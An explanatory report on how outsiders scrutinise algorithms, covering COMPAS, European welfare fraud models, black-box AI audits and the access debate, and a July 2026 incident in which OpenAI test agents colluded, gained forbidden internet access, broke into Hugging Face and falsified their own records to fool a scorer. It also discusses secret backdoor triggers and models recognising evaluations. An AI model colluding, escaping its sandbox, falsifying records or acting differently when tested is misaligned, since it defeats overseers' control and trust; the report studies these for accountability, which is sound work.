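If an agency refuses a request for information about an algorithm, the requester can ask a court to order disclosure. A court can also rule against the government partly because of its secrecy. In February 2020, after civil society groups sued, the District Court of The Hague struck down the legal basis of SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government databases to look for welfare fraud. The government had not disclosed SyRI's risk model, so the judges could not check whether it discriminated, and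 they found the legislation too opaque to justify the intrusion into people's private lives.

Leaks, which exposed Meta's chatbot rules, can also reveal internal warnings that officials would never release voluntarily. Finally, affected people can ask for their own records. European data protection law entitles them to a copy of the data an agency holds about them, and in 2026 French groups launched Espace de droits, a website that helps claimants request their data and an explanation of decisions. But most people don't know that an algorithm flagged them, as David Nolan of Amnesty International pointed out to Lighthouse Reports (2024), so they have no reason to ask.

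### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica tested whether it treated black and white defendants alike. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept the calculations secret, but Florida's strong public records laws required the sheriff's office in Broward County to release the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014.

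ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters then kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release. They matched names and birth dates to court and jail records, and counted someone as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new offence within two years. To compare errors, they used 7,214 people with enough follow-up and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The table gives their results, with reoffending rates calculated from their published counts.

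| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score. Northpointe rejected that measure and replied that the scores were equally predictive, since a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

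Both calculations can be correct. Suppose a tool rates two groups of 200 people each, and in both groups 70% of those it rates high risk and 30% of those it rates low risk reoffend. The tool is then equally predictive for both groups. But suppose half of group A reoffends and only 40% of group B does.

- In group A, the tool rates 100 people high risk, of whom 70 reoffend and 30 do not. Of the 100 it rates low risk, 30 reoffend and 70 do not. The false positive rate is 30 ÷ (30 + 70) = 30%.
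- In group B, it rates 50 people high risk, of whom 35 reoffend and 15 do not. Of the 150 it rates low risk, 45 reoffend and 105 do not. The false positive rate is 15 ÷ (15 + 105) = 12.5%.

A law-abiding member of group A is more than twice as likely to get a high rating as a law-abiding member of the other group, even though a high rating means the same thing in both groups. The tool has to rate more of group A as high risk because more of them reoffend, and some of those ratings will be wrong.

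The general relationship is:

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends (the base rate), v is the predictive value and m is the false negative rate. If two groups have different base rates but the same v and m, their false positive rates must differ, unless v is 100%, meaning the tool never raises a false alarm. In Broward County, p/(1 − p) was about 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so no imperfect tool could have satisfied both sides on every measure.

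Which measure matters more depends on what the score is for. A judge wants to know how likely a high-scoring defendant is to reoffend, which favours Northpointe's measure. But if a high score can keep someone in jail before trial, it also matters who is harmed by the mistakes, and ProPublica's measure captures that. Neither measure can show whether the base rates are fair. Both sides counted arrests rather than crimes, so if police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, the data are already biased.

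ProPublica's dataset also overstated the overall reoffending rate, at 45.1%, because it left out people with less than two years of follow-up unless they had already reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) put the correct rate at 36.2%. The correction also changes the predictive values, but it barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

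The reporters could not tell from the records what caused the difference. Just before publication, Northpointe gave them the basics of its formula, such as the use of education and employment, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. The story did not get COMPAS withdrawn. Less than two months later, in *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider the scores at sentencing as long as they received a written warning about the tool's limits, including a mention of studies that questioned whether COMPAS rated minority offenders too high. When the story ran, Broward County had been scoring people since at least 2013, and probably since about 2010, when researchers at Florida State University studied the tool's accuracy there.

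### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and could claim it back later. From the mid-2000s until 2019, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and often demanded back a year's allowance or more over a small mistake such as a missing signature. Many lost their savings or homes. From 2013, the authority also used a risk model to choose which applications to examine, and the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk.

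Braun, Constantaras and colleagues acknowledge in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that it is uncertain how much of the harm the model caused. The model helped decide whom officials looked at, but the ruinous demands came from a harsh reading of the law, so a test of the software alone would have missed most of the scandal.

Parents and their lawyers raised the alarm first. In 2017 the national ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies but can't give them orders, found that a single investigation by the authority had wronged hundreds of families. Reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws began publishing internal documents in 2018, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers. The reporting and the questioning helped each other, because ministers have to answer parliament and the documents showed when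 an answer was incomplete. When parents asked for their own files in 2019, they received page after page of blacked-out text.

For years, the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing demands, so even a parent with a good lawyer and all the documents could lose. The court changed its interpretation of the law in October 2019.

The data protection authority could demand the tax authority's internal records. In July 2020 it found that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and it later imposed fines of €2.75 million for this and €3.7 million for a separate fraud blacklist. Such fines are a weak deterrent because a public body pays them with taxpayers' money, which then returns to the treasury. Parliament could do more. Its committee questioned ministers and officials under oath and published its report, *Unprecedented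 Injustice*, in December 2020. The government resigned the following month, and the state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. The tax authority abandoned the risk model about seven years after introducing it.

### What Rotterdam handed over

In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports and its partner WIRED got the formula but not the outcomes, the reverse of what ProPublica had. From 2017 the city used a machine learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The model used 315 pieces of information, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

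After a year of negotiation, Rotterdam released the code and the working model. It withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead, but the source code of the web page with the charts contained the underlying records, without names. The city told Braun and colleagues that "this should not have happened". This method of oversight depends on such accidents, and the headline of Feathers (2023), *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, describes it fairly.

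The reporters had a working model, so they could run experiments that are impossible with documents alone. To isolate the effect of gender, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. The same method showed that people with poor Dutch were more than twice as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch, and that a migrant mother was over five times as likely as a single Dutch man.

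The training data had a different kind of fault. It included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Young people got higher scores, and age mattered more than any other variable, so a strong effect was based on very few examples.

But the reporters did not know which people had broken the rules, so they could not calculate false positive rates as ProPublica had. They could show that the model treated groups differently, but not how much differences in rule-breaking explained this. Rotterdam accepted the findings anyway and said its own tests had found similar bias.

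The city had stopped using the model in mid-2021, almost two years before the story ran in March 2023. WIRED attributes the pause to criticism from government-backed auditors, who had warned of biased results and found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The auditors therefore deserve more credit than the journalists for ending four years of use, though the journalists gave the public a much more detailed account of what had gone wrong.

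### Amsterdam's failed pilot

Lighthouse Reports sent Amsterdam a similar request in early 2023 and got the documents at once. The city was building a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation, and believed it had made the model fair. The model used only 15 variables, none of which was gender or ethnicity.

The law did not allow Amsterdam to share individual records, so the reporters designed tests, the city ran them on its own data, and the reporters received the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* suggests this arrangement as a template for other public bodies. It solves the privacy problem, but the outsiders have to trust the totals. The city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, though the newsroom saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers.

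The first version of the model had the same conflict as COMPAS. Among applicants who did not need investigating, it wrongly flagged 44% of non-Dutch people and 26% of Dutch people. But its flags were wrong more often for Dutch people (40%) than for non-Dutch people (33%). The city decided to equalise the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in each group, reasoning that the burden of needless investigations should fall evenly. It did this by giving some past cases more weight than others in training.

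The adjustment worked on old applications but failed on new ones. In a pilot on real applicants in summer 2023, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also led to more investigations, although the aim was to reduce them, and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam shelved the project that November.

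A council of welfare recipients had sharply criticised the plan beforehand, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. But the decisive evidence came from the city's own pilot, which lasted about three months. This outcome, the best of the group, depended on a public body that wanted to know whether its system worked and had the skill to find out. Outsiders can check such an evaluation, but they couldn't have run the pilot.

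### Sweden's supervisor and Sweden's secrecy

Sweden has one of the world's oldest freedom of information laws, yet its Social Insurance Agency was the most secretive body Lighthouse Reports dealt with, according to the newsroom's *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. From October 2021, the agency refused nearly every request for information about its fraud models, arguing that disclosure would help cheats. The reporters went to court twice. The agency once refused to give them figures it had already published in its annual reports.

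In 2018 the agency's independent supervisor, ISF, found that a model used to check parents who claimed benefits while caring for sick children did not treat people equally. The agency rejected this conclusion. When the reporters asked ISF for the data behind its report, ISF released the same dataset that the agency had withheld.

The dataset covered 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model chose 5,082 of them, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases show how often each group actually makes mistakes, and so whether different base rates can explain the model's choices. Base rates can't explain the gender disparity, because women made no more mistakes than men but the model was over 1.5 times as likely to select them. Its selections were also slightly less accurate for women, so a defence like Northpointe's isn't available for gender.

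People with a foreign background who had made no mistake were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated as equally blameless people with a Swedish background. But the model's selections were 1.2 times as accurate for the foreign-background group. The data were seven years old when Lighthouse Reports published the findings with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet in November 2024. The agency did not dispute the analysis, but argued that selection was no disadvantage because a human investigator made the final decision. However, selection does disadvantage parents whose payments stop during the investigation.

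Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025. The agency under inspection replied in September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case on 18 November without deciding whether the model had been lawful, because the activity IMY had meant to examine had ended. The system dated from 2013, according to Computer Weekly, so it ran for about 12 years, including seven after ISF's warning.

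### France's replacement model

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has scored claimants since 2010, according to an amendment that opposition members proposed in the Assemblée nationale. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, explains that the system analyses data on more than 32 million people a month and that a low income, unemployment or disability benefits can raise a person's score. In October 2024, La Quadrature and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to intervene. Ten more organisations joined them in January 2026.

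By then the Défenseur des droits, France's official ombudsperson, had told the court that the algorithm discriminated. The challengers had also obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 which, they say, recognised discriminatory effects. CNAF had earlier told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

CNAF kept the system but introduced a new model in January 2026, which it calls "more transparent", and published the source code. It also created an ethics committee that includes claimants' associations. The agency reports that its checks uncovered €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million the year before. However, that total covers all its checks, including those prompted by inconsistencies in a file or a tip from another body, so it doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed.

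The published code is for the new model, but CNAF was still using the old one when it made the decision that the groups are challenging, which leaves a gap in the evidence. La Quadrature du Net requested the old code on 28 January and had received no reply when it filed its submission to the court in February. The groups expected a hearing in the spring and want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. There appears to have been no ruling by early December 2026.

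### Which parts of the state did the outsiders need?

| System | Use before it stopped or changed | Result | State institutions that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS in Broward County | At least 3 years before ProPublica's story | Kept | Florida's public records law |
| Dutch childcare benefits model | About 7 years, with wrongful demands going back further | Withdrawn; parents compensated | Parliament, data protection authority, courts |
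| Rotterdam | 4 years | Withdrawn before the story | Auditors; information law for the later analysis |
| Amsterdam | A pilot of about 3 months | Withdrawn before the story | The city's own evaluation; information law |
| Sweden | About 12 years | Withdrawn | ISF, information law, data protection authority |
| France | About 15 years | Changed and kept | Ombudsperson and Conseil d'État, with no known ruling |

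Outsiders were good at detecting harm and verifying official claims, and information laws let them compel some of the evidence. They could not order an agency to stop or make it pay. Some state bodies lacked these powers too. ISF, for example, had the data and expertise and reached the right answer in 2018, but the agency was free to reject its conclusions. Better-staffed supervisors would therefore help only if they could also give orders.

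An agency can also escape judgment on a model by replacing it. That is good for future claimants, but it doesn't help people whom the old model wrongly selected, who may need a finding that the model was unlawful before they can seek compensation. To prevent this, regulators could complete an inspection even after an agency drops the system, and legislators could require agencies to keep old versions for anyone who later challenges a decision.

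## How much can academics learn by testing a system from outside?

Reporters spent years obtaining the records behind government fraud software. Academics who study commercial AI can often start right away, because companies sell access to their models to almost anyone. These researchers usually have only black-box access, but they can still test many of the companies' claims with well-chosen inputs.

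### How a black-box audit works

Suppose an insurer claims that its chatbot answers questions as accurately in Spanish as in English. A research team could test this in five steps.

1. Choose a claim that the results could disprove. "Our chatbot is fair" is too vague, but "our chatbot makes no more mistakes in Spanish than in English" is specific enough.
2. Build the test inputs. The team collects questions that customers really ask, writes down the correct answers, and hires translators so that only the language differs.
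3. Query the system. The team asks each question in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and records the date, because the company may change the model without notice.
4. Compare the groups. Graders mark each answer right or wrong, ideally after someone has translated the Spanish answers, so that they don't know which language each one came from.
5. Estimate the uncertainty. The team works out whether chance alone could explain the difference.

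The last step determines how big the test has to be. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). If the chatbot really gets 10% of answers wrong in English and 15% in Spanish, the number of questions needed in each language is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

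Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for 5% significance and 80% power. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 questions per language. With only 100 per language, the team would miss the difference about four times in five. If the Spanish error rate were 12.5%, the team would need about 2,500, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of questions. The formula treats the two sets of questions as unrelated, so a team that asks the same questions in both languages may need somewhat fewer.

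Rare failures are much harder to rule out. Suppose the team also checks whether the chatbot ever reveals another customer's details, and sees no case in 3,000 trials. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean trials would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore rule out only rates above roughly 0.1%. A chatbot that has a million conversations a day could still leak details in up to 1,000 of them. This limit also applies only to conversations like those in the test, and an attacker would try different ones.

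### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an influential early audit of this kind, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) that guesses a person's sex from a photo. It first examined two existing sets of test photos and found that about 80% and 86% of the people in them had lighter skin. A company's software could score well on such photos while failing badly on people with darker skin.

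They therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and the African and Nordic populations are towards opposite ends of the range of skin colours. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The table shows each product's error rate in April and May 2017.

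| | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Neither the overall figures nor a comparison by sex or skin colour alone would show the problem. Face++ was more accurate for darker-skinned men than for any other group, yet it misclassified a third of darker-skinned women. The set included about 270 of these women, so the margin of error on IBM's 34.7% error rate for them is about six percentage points either way, far too small to explain the gap.

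Poor photos could have explained the errors, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this using only the South African portraits, which were of consistently good quality and included many people of both skin types. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no mistakes on anyone else.

The researchers could not tell from outside why the software made more errors on darker-skinned women. The companies did not describe their training data, which may have included too few darker-skinned women, or too few of the face shapes and hairstyles common among them. Parliamentary portraits are also easy to classify because the light is good and people face the camera, so the error rates on everyday photos were probably higher.

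In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested whether publicity had made a difference. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit. When the test was repeated in August 2018, their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, so none of the three can have been above about 17%. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

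This is good evidence that naming a company can make it fix a fault, but the comparison covers only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name. The first audit did not test Amazon or Kairos, so nobody can tell from it whether they had been improving too. The companies could also download the test photos, and some of the gain might be specific to those faces. A fairer retest would use photos that no company had seen.

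### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Some faults are in a model's training data, where black-box queries can't reliably find them. LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web. The non-profit LAION published it for anyone to use, and developers trained versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that has since largely closed.

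Thiel found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). An outsider had already reported a suspicious entry in August 2022 to Hugging Face, which hosted the list, and an engineer who had worked on LAION-5B replied seven months later. Rumours continued, but nobody had measured the problem before Thiel.

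One reason is that US federal law makes it a crime to view, search for or possess such images, with no general exception for research, so Thiel had to find them without looking at them. Thiel explained how in an interview for Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

The team first sent PhotoDNA the links that LAION's filter had rated most likely to be sexually explicit. This Microsoft service fetches an image and compares its digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The team passed any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view them. LAION-5B also came with a mathematical description of each image, which the team used to search for images resembling the confirmed ones. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates. The team also used a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, to find abuse images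 that were not yet in any database, and the Canadian centre checked the most likely results.

Even a skilled team could not have done this work legally without these partners. Other countries give outsiders more legal freedom. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation has an agreement with prosecutors that allows it to view and keep such images for its work.

Thiel's count was almost certainly too low, because about 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked. Developers who had downloaded the images earlier might still have had them. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times as high. But LAION (2024) compared its list with more than 16 million fingerprints of images and links from child protection groups, and removed 2,236 links. It called 2,236 an upper bound that refuted the larger estimates.

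LAION's figure is an upper bound only for images that those groups already knew about. It also relied on exact fingerprints, which no longer match if someone resizes or otherwise changes an image. LAION therefore hasn't ruled out Thiel's estimate, though that estimate was only a guess.

LAION withdrew the list on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. It complained that it had heard about the findings from a journalist rather than from Stanford, and so had lost weeks when it could have acted. That is a fair criticism, since security researchers normally warn whoever can fix a fault before they publish it. When LAION cleaned the list, it deleted tens of millions of other links along with the illegal ones, because otherwise anyone could have found the illegal links by comparing the old and new versions.

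Correcting the list did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards, and believed there were thousands of them. Runway, which released version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), but it could not recall the copies on other people's computers.

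Thiel could do this analysis only because LAION had published its data. Thiel suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but nobody outside could check because their makers kept the training data secret. If only open projects can be caught, developers have a reason to be less open.

### The argument over access

Computer scientists disagree about how much an auditor can learn without seeing inside a system. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should have white-box access, which lets them inspect a model's internal workings and train it further. They also want auditors to have outside-the-box access, meaning access to the code, documents, training data and results of the company's own tests.

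The basic argument against relying on black-box testing is that no finite number of queries can guarantee that a system is safe, because there are far too many possible inputs. For example, somebody may have trained a model to misbehave only when it receives a secret phrase, which an auditor is unlikely to guess. A black-box auditor also sees the whole product rather than its parts. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer, which matters if someone steals the model without the filter. And a company that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

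With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures by calculating how small changes to an input would affect the output, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model on a few harmful examples to see whether dangerous abilities come back, since safety training often suppresses them without removing them.

Internal access may even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box auditor can only look for flattery across many test conversations. But if a white-box auditor finds no trace of a user's politics in the model's internal calculations, the model probably can't adapt its answers in that way.

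Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum for any useful audit because the same method works on any kind of model, the results reflect how the system behaves, and the company reveals less than it would by opening up the model. Black-box access can be necessary without being enough, so the two positions are compatible. The practical disagreement is with companies that want to stop at the minimum. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

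Their case has weak points too. They concede that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, and that some of the most effective attacks on language models are prompts that people write by hand, which need no special access. Researchers have also developed attacks on open models that then worked on closed ones such as GPT-4.

Companies object that auditors could leak their trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their tools remotely while the model stays on the company's servers, or work in a secure room at its offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors already handle confidential records under contracts and professional rules.

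### Measuring what access is worth

Both 2024 papers argued mainly from principle and earlier research. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much access helps an auditor, compared with data (the number of queries or recorded conversations) and computing power. Cen also co-wrote the defence of black-box access.

Researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job on models for which the researchers already knew the right answer. They varied the probe's access, data and size, ran each combination 64 times, and recorded how well the probe did. The access ranged from the model's output back through its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation.

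| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the company report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) |
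| Access | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Text of the reply, word probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model |
| Computing power (size of probe) | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
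| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access, mostly to a single hidden layer |

In the fairness audits, deeper access reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more queries reduced it by 4 to 10, except with the smaller probes. This is expected because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. With 50 queries per group, a simple comparison of those averages can have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so more queries help an auditor much more than looking inside the model does.

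The second task was to catch a cheating company. For example, when a researcher asks a lender's model about one applicant, the lender might secretly return the model's answer for a similar applicant who got the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. On average, seeing the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

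Those gains imply that the average probe with full access scored only about 0.69, although the best scored higher. A determined company could also fake the internal data, though that is harder than changing a yes to a no.

In the third task, researchers had told language models either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model that normally knew the answer got it wrong when told to deceive. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probes' scores by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Without hidden layers, probes trained on 3,000 conversations scored 0.90. With one layer, they scored 0.92 after training on 100 conversations and 0.98 after training on 3,000. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma.

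The probes were much worse at recognising kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied by changing its answer for a user with harmful intentions, some probes did no better than chance. More data often made the probes worse at recognising new kinds of lie, and for some kinds so did more access. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned features specific to one kind of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor with excellent access could therefore be confident in a wrong result.

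These results support Casper and colleagues on manipulation, where outputs alone gave the auditor no usable evidence. The results only partly support their position on lies, because one layer provided most of the benefit, and a company could share that layer without sharing the whole model. For fairness audits, a university may do better to put its effort into queries than into negotiating for access.

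The experiments leave much of the argument untested, though. The classifiers were tiny, with five inputs each, and the auditors did not search for failures with white-box attacks, train the models further or read company documents. Goyal and colleagues cite another exercise in which a team with access to a model's internals and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access failed. The charts in Goyal and colleagues' paper also show the best of the 64 runs, which a real auditor could not identify without already knowing the answers.

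### What outside tests can't reach

Black-box auditors can't detect some harms, however many queries they send. They can't tell how many people received a dangerous answer, as with Meta's chatbots, because only the company has the conversation logs. EU law gives researchers some rights to data from large online platforms, but most AI companies can refuse to share theirs. Auditors also can't query a model after its owner replaces it, as France's benefits agency did with its model in January 2026.

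Models can also behave differently when tested. Goyal and colleagues point to evidence that language models often recognise when they are being evaluated. A model that behaves well only because it recognises the test would pass a black-box audit, and the auditor could not tell that it behaves worse for ordinary users.

The biggest gap in outside testing is models that companies use only internally, because outsiders can't query them. Developers test new models before release and may use them in their own research, so a dangerous model can do harm before the public has heard of it. For example, no academic could have examined the OpenAI models that hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Even the three outside researchers whom OpenAI later allowed to investigate could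 not query the main model involved.

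## What happens when the company decides what investigators may see?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately began communicating during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

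OpenAI then invited two outside organisations to investigate: METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the break-in. No law required OpenAI to let anyone in, so it was able to set most of the terms.

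### Why OpenAI probably had no duty to report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which involve actual harm, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists these three as tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury, loss of control with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

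A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if this hurts nobody. This duty applies only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. They argue that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to see whether its models would deceive it or attack a real company. They think the risk condition would be the hardest to meet, and conclude that OpenAI "arguably" had no duty to report.

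Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before METR found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. That finding strengthens the case that there was deception, although the agents seem to have been trying to fool the test's automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff. It would still be doubtful that the catastrophic risk condition was met, so OpenAI was probably free to say nothing.

Even a mandatory report wouldn't have told the public much. It would have needed little more than a date and a brief summary, and *SB 53* exempts such reports from public records requests. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it.

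In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into other companies' systems. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the head of an AI control company says such rules might be necessary and might also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for compliance. The proposal, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, covers monitoring and security but doesn't mention access for outside investigators.

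### Seven questions and 18 days

On 28 July METR had published its own view of what an investigation of this kind should cover. The central questions were what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them, according to The Decoder. The next day METR reached an agreement with OpenAI that limited the investigation to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
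2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six closely match questions on METR's own list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. But the agreement left out three other topics METR had proposed: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

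The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did, but not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them. OpenAI's own technical report acknowledged that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists three missed chances, beginning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. OpenAI engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR did not see that report before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking its claims.

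OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that a model first gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Hugging Face's account supports the end date, but METR had no remit to check the start date. Nearly all the material the investigators saw dates from 7 July or later, which may be why Forlini gives the period as 7 to 13 July.

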